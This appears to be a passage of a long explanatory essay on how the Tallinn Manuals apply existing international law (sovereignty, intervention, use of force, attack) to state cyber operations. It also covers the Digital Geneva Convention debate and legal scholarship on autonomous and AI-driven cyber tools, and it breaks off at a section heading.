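# The Tallinn Manual experts on whether existing international law covers AI-enabled cyber operations

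## How the Tallinn Manuals applied existing law to cyber operations, 2009 to 2017

The Tallinn Manuals are two books, published in 2013 and 2017, in which groups of lawyers set out how international law governs cyber operations. Both groups worked from the premise that existing law covers these operations. Michael Schmitt, the law professor who directed both projects, and other lawyers who worked on them hold that existing law still applies when software, rather than a person, decides what to do next.

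### The experts and their two books

In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institute in Tallinn, Estonia, invited a group of lawyers and technical specialists to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. Cyber operations against Estonia in 2007, and against Georgia during its war with Russia in 2008, had drawn governments' attention to the subject. Stuxnet, the worm that hit Iranian nuclear facilities, followed in 2010, while the experts were working on the manual.

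Lawyers had not settled whether existing international law applied to cyber warfare. According to the introduction to NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), one view was that the law of armed conflict applied in full, because the International Court of Justice had held that it covers any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed". The opposite view relied on an older ruling that states may generally do what international law does not forbid, and on the lack of any treaty dealing directly with cyber warfare.

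The first group, about twenty people, agreed unanimously that existing international law applies to cyber operations. Schmitt told AP just before publication that "international law applies to cyberweapons like it applies to any other weapons." The group considered only two bodies of law. The jus ad bellum governs when a state may use force, and consists chiefly of the UN Charter's ban on force and its right of self-defence. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, regulates how the parties fight once a conflict exists.

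All the experts had to agree to each of the 95 rules in that first edition. The commentary under each rule explains it and records the experts' disagreements. Requiring unanimity made the rules less precise. Schmitt acknowledged in Just Security, when the second edition came out, that the rules are broadly drafted and that the commentary is the heart of the book. Readers who want to know the Manual's position on a disputed point therefore need to notice how the commentary describes the support for each view. Jensen (2018), a member of both expert groups, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that "some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" normally means one or two. If the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it.

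The 2013 edition left out most cyber activity between states. Rosenzweig, in *Tallinn 2.0*, called it magisterial but of modest practical importance, since nearly all cyber conflict stays below the level of an armed attack. By then the CCDCOE had started a second project, on peacetime law, with a new group of experts. Jensen says the first group had been criticised as too Western, and the second had members from Thailand, Japan, China and Belarus, along with specialists in human rights, space and telecommunications law. States had kept their distance from the first project, but for the second the Dutch foreign ministry convened more than fifty states and international organisations in The Hague to comment on drafts. All five permanent members of the Security Council attended. Schmitt recalls that a US State Department representative found a basic error there, which led the experts to rewrite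 much of a chapter.

NATO CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017) contains 154 rules written by two groups of experts. The first group remains responsible for the rules on force and armed conflict and the second for the peacetime rules, and neither vetted the other's work.

Neither edition is legally binding. The experts acted in a personal capacity, and the introduction states that their conclusions do not represent the views of NATO, the CCDCOE or the states that commented. The experts believed they were restating customary law, which can bind states and arises when states follow a practice because they think the law requires it. Whether a rule in the manual binds states therefore depends on whether it describes customary law correctly.

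The manuals are open to challenge because the evidence behind them was thin. The 2017 introduction concedes that most state practice in cyberspace is classified and that public statements of legal opinion are sparse. The 2013 group went further and wrote that it would be an exaggeration to call every assertion in its manual incontrovertible. By 2015, two United Nations groups of governmental experts had also accepted the general premise that existing international law applies in cyberspace, but the Tallinn experts' positions on the details rested mostly on their agreement with one another.

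### Asking what an operation does

The experts used much the same method for each rule. They took a rule that predates computers, identified the result that triggers it, and asked whether a cyber operation could produce that result. Their model was chemical weapons, which everyone accepts can be used to carry out an attack, even without kinetic force, because of their effects on people. By the same reasoning, the experts argued in NATO CCDCOE's 2013 manual that an operator who takes over a dam's control system and floods the valley below has carried out an attack, just as a bomber does by breaching the dam, even if the control system is undamaged.

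The analogy to older weapons works well when a cyber operation causes physical harm. It fails when an operation only disables a system temporarily or deletes files without further effects, because older weapons seldom did either. Most of the experts' disagreements concern these cases.

An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. State A's military cyber unit remotely breaks into the system that runs the cranes at a commercial container port in state B. In one version, the lockout, the unit shuts the operators out for two days and then restores their access, and the cranes run as before. In the other, the bricking, the unit's code permanently disables the cranes' electronic controllers by ruining their software, and the port stays shut until engineers replace the controllers.

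A state breaks international law when an act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. Attribution here means the legal question of whether conduct counts as the state's own, as distinct from the factual question of who did it. State A's armed forces are an organ of the state, so the operation in the port case is attributable to A, and only breach remains to be decided.

### Sovereignty and intervention

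Rule 4 of the 2017 edition forbids states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Some government lawyers deny that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right, a dispute that became public as the book appeared. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017), by the manual's director and managing editor, explains that the group assessed violations on two bases: how far the operation infringes the target state's territorial integrity, and whether it interferes with or usurps inherently governmental functions.

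The experts agreed that an operation violates territorial sovereignty if it causes physical damage, injury, or a loss of functionality that requires repair or replacement of the targeted cyber infrastructure or equipment on which it relies. The bricking is therefore a violation. The experts reached no consensus on remote operations with lesser effects. Some set the threshold at damage or lasting loss of function. Others would have set it lower but could not agree where, so whether the lockout is a violation remains unsettled.

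The lockout would probably be a violation if the port's system also collected customs duties for B, because interfering with a governmental function is a violation even without damage. It would probably also be a violation if A's agent had walked into the port and loaded the malware from a USB stick, because under the commentary that Jensen quotes, the agent's presence on B's soil would make it one. The experts had difficulty with remote operations, which most states prefer.

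Rule 66 bars a state from intervening, including by cyber means, in another state's internal or external affairs. A prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern a matter that international law leaves the target free to decide, such as its choice of government or its foreign policy. The amount of damage matters very little. If A tells B that the cranes will move again once B drops its trade sanctions, A is coercing B over a choice that belongs to B, whether A used the lockout or the bricking. If A makes no demand and only wants to hurt B's trade or test its tools, the case for finding a prohibited intervention is weaker in both versions.

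Coercion is also the hardest part of the rule to apply. In his 2017 article, Schmitt gave the example of the Russian hack of the Democratic National Committee and the release of its emails during the US election, and said lawyers were debating whether it was coercive. He called such unsettled areas of law grey zones and accused Russia of operating skilfully within them.

### Use of force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another but does not define force. Under Rule 69, first published as Rule 11 in 2013, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "scale and effects" in its *Nicaragua* judgment to distinguish armed attacks from lesser uses of force.

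Operations that cause death, injury or physical destruction are easy to classify as uses of force. For other operations, the 2013 group adopted a method that Schmitt had proposed in a 1999 article. The method lists eight factors likely to influence other states when they decide whether to call an operation a use of force. The table applies these factors to the lockout.

| Factor | What states are likely to weigh | The lockout |
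|---|---|---|
| Severity | Physical harm, or else how far the consequences touch critical national interests | No physical harm, two days of lost trade |
| Immediacy | How soon the consequences arrive, and so how much time remains for diplomacy | At once |
| Directness | How short the chain from act to consequence is | Short for the idle cranes, longer for any shortages in shops |
| Invasiveness | How far the operation intrudes on the state, and how secure the system was | A civilian system, probably less guarded than a military one |
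| Measurability | How exactly anyone can count the effects | Easy to count in hours and ships |
| Military character | Any link with military operations | A military unit did it, to a commercial port |
| State involvement | How closely a state stands behind the operation | Complete |
| Presumptive legality | Whether the act belongs to a type that the law does not forbid as such, like espionage or economic pressure | Arguable, since A may call it economic pressure |

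Several of these factors point towards force, but the lockout would probably still fall short because severity matters most. The experts wrote that an operation that causes only inconvenience, such as a temporary denial of service, is unlikely to qualify however invasive it is. They also wrote that some may consider a massive operation that cripples an economy to be a use of force. If nearly all of B's food came through this one port and the lockout lasted two months, it could qualify even if nothing was physically damaged.

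The 2013 group said that the factors influence how states will judge a cyber operation but are not formal legal criteria. A government lawyer can use them to predict how other states are likely to react and warn a minister, but two lawyers can apply them in good faith and reach different conclusions.

The bricking is a stronger case. More than trivial physical damage to property is enough to make an operation a use of force, so the argument would be about whether a controller that no longer works but looks intact counts as damaged. Even if it does, B could respond with force only if the operation was also an armed attack, which the experts treat as the graver category (Rule 71), although not every state accepts that the two differ. The experts thought the law unclear on how much damage an armed attack requires, but agreed that a victim may have grounds to add up a series of smaller, related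 operations by the same originator. Without an armed attack, B would be limited to lesser remedies such as countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the wrong.

### Attack in armed conflict

"Attack" has a different meaning in IHL, and the experts warned readers not to confuse it with "armed attack". The IHL term applies regardless of who started the war, and it determines which operations are subject to the main rules protecting civilians. A party may not attack civilians or civilian objects, must refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and must take precautions. Rule 92, formerly Rule 30, defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. An unsuccessful operation, such as one stopped by a firewall, is still an attack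 if it would otherwise have been likely to do that harm.

If A and B are at war, whether A has attacked the port depends on what "damage" means, and the 2013 group disagreed about this after long discussion. Some experts thought that interference with an object's functionality is never damage. The majority thought it is damage if someone must replace physical components to get the object working again, which would make the bricking an attack. The majority disagreed among themselves about whether it is also damage when reinstalling the operating system is enough. A few experts, which by Jensen's key means one or two people, would also have counted an operation after which the owner only has to restore data, since they thought it did not matter how an object had been disabled.

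Most of the group would not consider the lockout an attack, since it ends when A lifts it. Even if the port is wholly civilian, then, the ban on attacking civilian objects would not stop A from closing it for two days, unless A should have expected people to get hurt, for example by a load left swinging when a crane froze. The threshold also differs slightly from the one under Rule 4. Leaving equipment in need of repair is enough to violate sovereignty, whereas the majority's test for an attack requires that the equipment need replacement parts.

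The experts also disagreed about whether data is an "object" under IHL, which matters if A erases the port's cargo records but leaves the cranes alone. The majority held that data is not an object because it is intangible. A minority would have treated it as one for the purposes of targeting, since otherwise a belligerent could delete valuable civilian records without engaging the rules on attack. Under the definition of attack, however, the experts explained that tampering with data is an attack on people or physical things if it injures or damages them, and can sometimes be one if a machine depends on the data to function. Erasing the cargo records would meet neither condition if every machine kept running.

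### Law that applies and law that is enough

These cases show why it helps to distinguish applicability (whether a body of law governs an act at all) from adequacy (whether its rules forbid or deter what they should). The experts were unanimous about applicability. In one of their examples, which is close to the port case, one side in a war blocks email throughout the other's country and damages nothing. Every expert agreed that IHL governs the operation and that its rules on matters other than attack, such as the ban on collective punishment, still apply. The majority nevertheless concluded that the operation is not an attack, remarking that calling it one might be logical but that the law does not currently extend so far. Someone can accept all of that and still think the law inadequate. The experts were restating existing law and kept proposals for better law out of the manuals, so they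 could report such a gap but not fill it.

Neither edition has a rule on AI or autonomous tools, and neither group of experts adopted a general finding about them. The closest passages are in the 2013 group's commentary on attacks. One concerns malware that waits for a set time or a triggering event. The experts compared it to a landmine and concluded that planting it is already an attack if the intended consequences are serious enough, even if it never activates, though some members thought the attack occurs only when it activates. In the other, they wrote that the rules on attacks apply to someone who takes control of an enemy's armed drone and uses it to strike. Both passages deal with machines that act after a human has set them going, not with programs that choose their own route or target.

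One can infer, as later lawyers have, that the tool used does not matter under a test based on consequences. Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), an account of an expert panel, reports the view that the use of AI may be irrelevant to whether an operation is an attack. The inference is weaker where a rule also depends on what the attacker expected, as Rule 92 does, because the people who launch an autonomous tool may not be able to foresee what it will do. After the second edition, Schmitt addressed autonomy under his own name in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020), where he asked whether those two rules are "up to the task of governing autonomy in cyberspace."

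## A new treaty or better interpretation: from the Digital Geneva Convention to Tallinn Manual 3.0

Those who find the law on cyber operations inadequate can ask states for a new treaty or press them for a clearer interpretation of existing rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a treaty on 14 February 2017, days after the CCDCOE launched the second Tallinn Manual. Schmitt and his colleagues had chosen interpretation, which works only if states state publicly how they interpret the rules.

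### What Microsoft asked for

In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Smith started from a gap in peacetime law. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, but states had begun hacking civilians in peacetime. He pointed to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony in retaliation for a film, the theft of corporate intellectual property, and hacking around elections in 2016. Most of the cables, data centres and phones under attack were privately owned, and companies usually had to deal with an intrusion before any government did.

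Under the convention, governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would help companies detect and recover from attacks, and would have to report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Microsoft's policy paper *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* expanded these promises into ten clauses. Under these, states would also put no backdoors into mass-market products and would not hack the accounts of journalists or of citizens involved in elections. Some clauses were softer than the name suggests. For example, states could still conduct offensive operations if they limited them to avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure.

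Smith wanted technology companies to play a role like that of the Red Cross. They would form a "neutral Digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and helping no government to attack anyone. He also wanted an independent organisation, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose experts would examine particular attacks and publish the evidence of which state was behind them, so that states would know they would be exposed if they broke the rules.

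### How much was already law

Several lawyers replied that Smith had overlooked existing law. Jeutner (2019), in *The Digital Geneva Convention*, welcomed the proposal as a contribution to the debate but cited the second Tallinn Manual in calling Microsoft's picture of an unregulated cyberspace inaccurate. David Wallace and Mark Visger made a similar argument in an open letter to Smith, *Responding to the Call for a Digital Geneva Convention*, though they granted that enforcement was a problem. CCDCOE, which sponsored the manuals, titled a July 2017 news item "No Need for a 'Digital Geneva Convention'".

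They had a point, since neither of Microsoft's texts mentions the manual or the rules on sovereignty and intervention. In both, Microsoft drew on the voluntary norms in the 2015 report of the UN governmental experts but left out the rules of international law that the same experts had agreed apply to cyber activities.

Those rules would have helped with only some of Smith's own examples. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) wrote in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that the damage to Sony's computers violated US sovereignty if a state was responsible. The election hacking fell in a legal grey zone because it was unclear whether it counted as coercion. Stealing trade secrets remotely probably breaks no general rule because, on Schmitt and Vihul's account, international law prohibits only some ways of carrying out espionage, not espionage itself. The United States and China had promised each other in 2015 to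 stop commercial theft of this kind, but that was a political pledge between two governments. A state that merely keeps a software flaw to itself has not yet done anything on another state's territory, so Rule 4 does not apply.

The reply therefore refutes the idea that no law applies, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the law allows too much. Microsoft's Kaja Ciglic made that complaint when she answered the critics. *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention* (Ciglic, 2017) says that existing agreements were not specific enough and left victims without recourse.

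Dustin Lewis, a Harvard researcher on the law of armed conflict, worried about the effect of conflating the two complaints. The Perspective's *We All Carry Weapons In Our Pockets* (2019) quotes him asking whether the proposal would do more damage, by casting doubt on whether international law applies, than good, by spurring interest in legal norms. His worry was reasonable, since the same article dismisses existing law as insufficient on the mistaken ground that the UN Charter recognises aggression only when armed forces enter another country.

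Schmitt (2020) was more relaxed in *Taming the Lawless Void*. He listed Microsoft's convention among the non-state efforts that had clearly been a good influence, because they helped discredit the idea that cyberspace has no norms. He still thought a global treaty was unlikely.

### The Geneva analogy and the neutral companies

According to *Companies fighting for a digital Geneva Convention for cybercrime* (Boyd, 2017), two researchers at the CCDCOE, Tomáš Minárik and Kris van der Meij, objected to the model itself and called the idea "confusing and politically unrealistic." Minárik argued that the Geneva Conventions are part of IHL, so their framework offers little outside war. Van der Meij added that other law covers peacetime, citing the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. That example is weak, and the rule on sovereignty would have been a better one, because the convention's members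 undertake to make hacking a crime and to help one another's police, which does little to restrain a government's own military or intelligence service.

Microsoft's policy paper is explicitly about "times of peace", and Smith used the 1949 convention only as a precedent for governments agreeing to protect civilians. *Does the world need a digital Geneva Convention?* (Piper, 2018) reports that Maria Gurova of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought the proposals blurred the boundaries between humanitarian law, trade law and non-proliferation. But she liked the clause on reporting software flaws and thought it could be a way forward in the shorter term.

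Critics also challenged the comparison with the Red Cross. Jeutner pointed out that technology companies, unlike the Red Cross, are neither neutral nor non-profit. Sean Kanuck of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought strict neutrality might even be undesirable, since companies that refused to take part in any cyberattack would also be refusing to help against a genocidal regime. Joseph Guay and Lisa Rudnick of The Policy Lab, a think tank, countered that nobody could understand this kind of conflict without the private sector's knowledge, resources and reach, though that argument does not establish that the companies are neutral.

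On attribution, Jeutner objected that Smith had overlooked existing legal mechanisms. International courts are one, but they can normally hear a case only if both states have accepted their jurisdiction, and a state that hacks in secret has little reason to do so. Lété and Chase (2018), in *Shaping Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace*, thought the proposal met a real need, even if its name was a distraction. They wanted a non-governmental organisation to handle attribution.

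### Would states sign?

China, Russia and several Central Asian states had already proposed a code of conduct in 2011 and again in 2015. The United States rejected it as a charter for repression. *On the Shelf, But Close at Hand* (Mačák, 2019) gives several reasons to expect more failures. The technology changes too fast for states to settle on what they want, and no crisis has yet forced them to negotiate. Compliance is also hard to verify because it is hard to establish who did what.

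His main reason was what he called the glass house dilemma. In most fields strong states want loose rules and weak states want strict ones. But the states best at cyber operations also tend to depend most on computers, so they want loose rules for their own operations and strict ones for everyone else's.

Schmitt quotes a different objection, which Australia raised at a UN meeting in February 2020. Australia argued that a treaty would take years and would probably settle on the lowest common denominator, and that states "would still be left with the question of how to interpret it." The last point seems to me the best argument for the Tallinn approach, because it holds even if every state signs the treaty.

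Microsoft answered some of these objections. It pointed to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons as proof that states can agree on dangerous technology, and it accepted that voluntary commitments might have to come first. The attribution body was meant to address the problem of verification. The 2015 deal between the United States and China was also somewhat encouraging, because security experts told Piper that they saw fewer attacks from China afterwards. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, which showed that global agreement on some kind of cyber treaty was possible. However, that convention deals with criminals and police cooperation, and largely does not address states' own operations.

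The idea still has some supporters. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Carter Center's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict Exposes Need for Digital Geneva Convention* called for another look at it. A reflection published by the European Society of International Law proposes a third route, which is to refer the subject to the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Microsoft itself has more recently promoted a Digital Emblem, a machine-readable sign for the systems of hospitals and aid organisations. Its *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* explains that the emblem creates no new legal protections but makes those in IHL easier to act on. This approach is much closer to the Tallinn experts' thinking.

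### Do states use the manual's rules?

In 2020 Schmitt argued for interpreting existing law partly because the alternatives were weak. He thought new customary law was unlikely to form while states hid their operations and seldom explained them in legal terms. He admitted that the same obstacles hamper the interpretation of existing rules. He thought the difference was that a state that stays silent about an existing rule lets its rivals settle what the rule means.

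Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany had looked for evidence of this in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018). They examined eleven cyber operations carried out after the first manual to see whether the states involved had accepted its rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to do so, and found that states differed in how much they cared about legal certainty. Efrony and Shany described many states as following a "policy of optionality", keeping open whether to treat an incident as a legal matter at all. But they thought a growing need for joint responses to attacks might win the rules more support.

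The significance of states' silence on the manual depends on its legal status, which Efrony and Shany left vague. In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer noticed that they wrote of "Tallinn Rules" throughout, as though they were already law. If the manual restates customary law correctly, states that ignore it are neglecting binding law, but their silence is also a reason to doubt that the restatement is correct.

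In October 2018, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber attacks "in flagrant violation of international law" but did not name any rule that Russia had broken. Mačák tried to use the manual to supply the missing legal reasoning. He reasoned that copying emails from a television station probably did not violate sovereignty, because the station's systems kept working. The attempted attacks on the Foreign Office and a defence laboratory might have violated it, if they interfered with diplomacy or defence.

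Schmitt's 2020 article replied to more general sceptics, including officials who called cyberspace the Wild West. He argued that states were coming to see legal rules as "normative firewalls", which deter hostile operations by letting other states condemn them as unlawful. Clear rules also reduce the risk of escalation. If one state thinks its operation is lawful and the target disagrees, the target may respond with what it regards as a countermeasure, and the first state may see that response as a new violation and retaliate. Schmitt cited official statements from Australia, the Netherlands and France, among others, as evidence that states were choosing clarity.

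The evidence was thin because, as Schmitt partly acknowledged, only a few states had published their views. Those that publish are also likely to be those that favour clear rules, so they may not be typical. Schmitt also explained that a law-abiding government might prefer ambiguity because clear limits would bind it but not its less scrupulous opponents. In 2017 a UN expert group failed to agree on a report because Russia, China, Cuba and others opposed references to self-defence and IHL, even though Russia and China had earlier signalled that they accepted them. States could therefore bargain even over whether existing law applies.

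### The dispute over sovereignty

Britain, a close ally, posed the hardest test for the interpretive approach. On 23 May 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, denied that international law contains a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. In his view, sovereignty is a principle from which other rules derive, such as those on intervention and the use of force, and a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaches one of those rules.

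This matters because most hostile operations by states can breach only the rule on sovereignty, as Schmitt and Vihul pointed out. Few are coercive enough to count as intervention or harmful enough to count as force. The port case from the previous section shows how far the readings diverge when state A makes no demand. The table compares the British view with those of the expert group and France, which announced in 2019 that any effects a state produces on its territory by digital means breach French sovereignty.

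| Reading of sovereignty | The lockout (two days, then restored) | The bricking (controllers ruined) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No violation | No violation |
| Expert group | No consensus | Violation |
| France | Violation | Violation |

If there is no violation, and no breach of another rule, B may not take countermeasures.

In 2017, Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, a serving and a former senior lawyer at the US Department of Defense, put forward much the same argument that Wright later made for Britain. Schmitt and Vihul replied to them nine months before Wright made it. They cited cases in which states, courts or the Security Council had condemned conduct, such as flying through another state's airspace without permission, as a violation of sovereignty rather than as intervention or force. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had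 violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters, and did not rest that finding on intervention or force.

These cases are good evidence that sovereignty can be a rule in its own right, but weaker evidence that the rule covers remote hacking, because nearly all of them involve someone or something physically crossing a border. Schmitt and Vihul acknowledged that the Tallinn group had extended the rule to remote operations by analogy. On their reading, Corn and Taylor could accept every precedent as a separate ban on a particular kind of act and still say that states have not yet made such a ban for cyber operations. The two sides disagree about whether the particular bans are based on a general rule.

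Corn and Taylor also worried that such a rule would stop states from disrupting terrorists' servers abroad and from spying. Schmitt and Vihul thought this exaggerated, because remote spying does not as such violate sovereignty, and an operation that doesn't damage or disable anything may well be lawful. They also warned that every state could use an exception for counterterrorism, including those that count peaceful dissent as terrorism.

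Schmitt wrote that no other state had adopted the British view by 2020. The Netherlands had called respect for sovereignty "an obligation in its own right", and Switzerland, Austria and the Czech Republic had taken the same position. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said only that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace is necessarily unlawful. Schmitt read this statement as compatible with his own view, but it is also compatible with Britain's.

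Because Britain had denied the rule in May 2018, it could not use the most obvious legal argument against Russia that October. Wright had tried to reduce this disadvantage by treating attacks on essential medical services as prohibited intervention. Schmitt objected that the rule on intervention protects a state's choices, not particular targets. The WannaCry ransomware, which he attributes to North Korea, disrupted British hospitals in 2017 but was not meant to change British health policy.

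### National positions and the third manual

Since then, more governments have published national positions, which are official statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research counted 37 states with one in October 2026. That is many more than the handful Schmitt had in 2020, but still under a fifth of the UN's members.

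The CCDCOE has been helping more states write national positions. In 2025 it and the University of Exeter launched a 176-page handbook on how to do so, by Mačák, Talita Dias and Ágnes Kasper, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*. Mačák had argued in 2019 that non-state projects matter because states react to them, and that even Britain's rejection of the manual's view on sovereignty confirmed the manual's influence. The rejection may show influence, but it is hardly evidence that the manual has the law right. For the same reason, states' agreement with the manual would be weaker support for it if the CCDCOE, the manual's sponsor, had helped them write their positions than if they had reached that agreement independently.

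These positions are among the sources for Tallinn Manual 3.0, a five-year project that the CCDCOE launched in 2021. The CCDCOE says the project will revise the earlier editions based on state practice, official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship. Experts anywhere can comment on the existing rules through an online tool. Like the earlier editions, the new one will not be binding. Schmitt again directs the project and is co-general editor. He told the University of Reading that the manual had to be revised to remain accurate, because states were now taking positions on the law through their statements and practice.

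The other co-general editor is Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at Reading. Work on the third edition was evidently under way in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Milanovic's Just Security author page, from November 2025 or later, describes the project as ongoing, and the edition is still in preparation as the planned five years run out.

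The Tallinn Manual 3.0 group has far more official material than its predecessors had, but it faces a new difficulty because states have now publicly disagreed about the rule that matters most for everyday cyber operations. The manual can record this disagreement, which only states can resolve.

The official material is less helpful on AI. The UN institute's figure is a count of positions and doesn't show how many address AI, and the CCDCOE did not mention AI in its call for contributions to the third edition. A manual on AI in warfare is a separate project. Some of the existing wording would still cover autonomous tools. The French test depends on the effects in France and on whether they were produced by a state organ or by someone acting under a state's instructions, direction or control. It would cover a program that chose its own route into a French network, provided the effects were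 still linked to a state in one of these ways.

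## Whether autonomy changes the law: the argument of 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021 the CCDCOE ran a project on cyber tools that work without a person steering them in real time. Until then lawyers had mostly discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, left out cyber tools, partly because the drafters lacked time. Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga wrote an exploratory study for the centre in 2019. The book that followed, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), has thirteen chapters by lawyers and technical specialists, including Schmitt and Jensen. The contributors gave only their own views, so the book has no agreed rules like those in the manuals.

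The 2019 study defined autonomy as a system's ability to "perform some task without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". An autonomous cyber capability does this for some significant function, but may depend on people for everything else. Stuxnet qualifies because, once inside the Iranian plant, it manipulated the control systems without further instructions. Many firewalls also qualify. The definition is deliberately broad, so conclusions about a firewall that follows fixed rules may not apply to an AI system that works out its own methods.

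### Who answers for the tool

Schmitt adopted this definition in his 2020 article, which came out of the project and is the fullest statement of the view that autonomy leaves the law as it was. He starts with attribution, arguing that an autonomous tool is not an actor in the legal system. People program it and, more importantly, decide to use it. If those people act for a state, the operation is the state's own, whatever the tool goes on to do and whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Autonomy can make it harder to find out who launched an operation, but that is a problem of evidence.

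Whether an operation breaches sovereignty depends on its effects. Suppose a military unit of state A releases a program that finds its own way to the crane controllers in state B's port and ruins them. The result is the same as if an operator had done it from a keyboard, so the legal answer is the same. The old disagreements also remain, including the one about the lockout and Britain's denial that a rule on sovereignty exists. Schmitt applies the same reasoning to governmental functions. A tool that seeks out and disrupts one candidate's campaign computers interferes with an election. A police program that breaks into criminals' servers abroad without consent usurps the other state's power to enforce its own laws.

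Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army, tested this reasoning on a more capable tool. The makers of the real Stuxnet knew exactly which equipment it would encounter and wrote its rules accordingly. Haataja imagined an "AI Stuxnet" that is given only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and learns how to achieve it. If it did the same damage, he would conclude, as he did for the real Stuxnet, that its use was a use of force and a prohibited intervention. He found no novel legal issues but a higher risk of violations, because such a tool is more likely to do things its makers did not expect. Haataja had contributed to the CCDCOE book, so his study isn't an independent check on it, but his reasoning on this point is hard to fault under a test based on effects.

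### Breaches by accident

Unexpected results raise the question of whether a state must have intended to do wrong to be responsible. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which Schmitt treats as a reliable statement of customary law, set no general rule on this. The answer depends on the rule in question; the rule against genocide, for example, requires intent.

A state can violate another state's sovereignty without intending to. Schmitt imagines a state that sends an autonomous tool to map a computer system in another country. Spying of this kind is not generally unlawful, and the state wants no damage, but the tool unexpectedly damages the system. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated the other country's sovereignty. The second Tallinn expert group had already taken the same position on unintended consequences. Haataja says the same of the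 use of force. Stuxnet spread to computers in several other countries without harming them, but if it had wrecked equipment there on the scale it did in Iran, its users would have used force against those countries as well.

Intervention is different, because coercion implies a purpose. On Schmitt's account, a state must be trying to deprive another state of a choice that the other is entitled to make. If an autonomous tool has that effect unexpectedly, the state using it has not broken the rule. In one of his examples, a tool steals vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories close temporarily to check whether their data is intact, which delays the vaccine. The state behind the theft did not intend the delay, so on this reading there is no prohibited intervention.

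The gap this leaves is fairly narrow for anyone who accepts that sovereignty is a rule. A violation of sovereignty requires no intent, and Schmitt counts managing a pandemic as an inherently governmental function, so the delay might still be a violation. The gap is clearer where an operation neither does enough damage nor touches a governmental function. Schmitt gives privately run universities as an example of something a state may regulate but that is not inherently governmental. If A's tool unexpectedly shut such universities in B for a week, A might well have broken neither rule. On the British view the gap is much wider, since even the mapping tool that ruins a system would breach nothing unless the harm amounted to a use of force.

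Haataja narrows the gap in one respect by arguing that the test is the state's purpose in using the tool, not whether it foresaw each technical effect. A state that sets out to coerce therefore cannot excuse itself because its software did so in an unexpected way. That purpose can be hard to prove, however, and a state that did mean to coerce could plausibly blame an unpredictable program.

### Mistakes of fact and the third state

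Schmitt's other main example reverses the roles in the port case. State A is now the victim of a wrong by state B and uses an autonomous tool against B as a countermeasure. The tool spreads to state C, which has done nothing wrong, and permanently disables computers there. A's right to take countermeasures excuses what it does to B, but not what it does to C. If A should have known that the tool would spread, it has violated C's sovereignty. The case is harder if A honestly and reasonably believed that the tool would not spread.

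Lawyers are divided about such mistakes. Marko Milanovic, now co-general editor of the third manual, has pointed out that an honest and reasonable mistake can excuse a state under human rights law and IHL. The second Tallinn group thought that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence excuses the use of force, although the International Court of Justice seemed to decide otherwise in its *Oil Platforms* judgment. Most of the group agreed with the International Law Commission that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. They worried that a more forgiving rule would lead to more countermeasures and to escalation. A minority would have excused honest and reasonable mistakes about countermeasures too, because they thought states must be able to defend themselves against lesser wrongs as well as armed attacks.

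Schmitt sides with the stricter view and applies it to C. A state owes reparation only for a wrongful act, so if the mistake excused A, C would have to bear the loss from A's error. He adds that the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for that state to carry the risk. The argument is persuasive on fairness, but it goes further than the authorities he cites on countermeasures. The Commission was writing about a state that is wrong about whether it has suffered an unlawful act, not one that is wrong about where its response will end up. Schmitt himself calls the law on mistakes unsettled, and he is predicting that states will reject the excuse.

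### What an automatic hack-back has to get right

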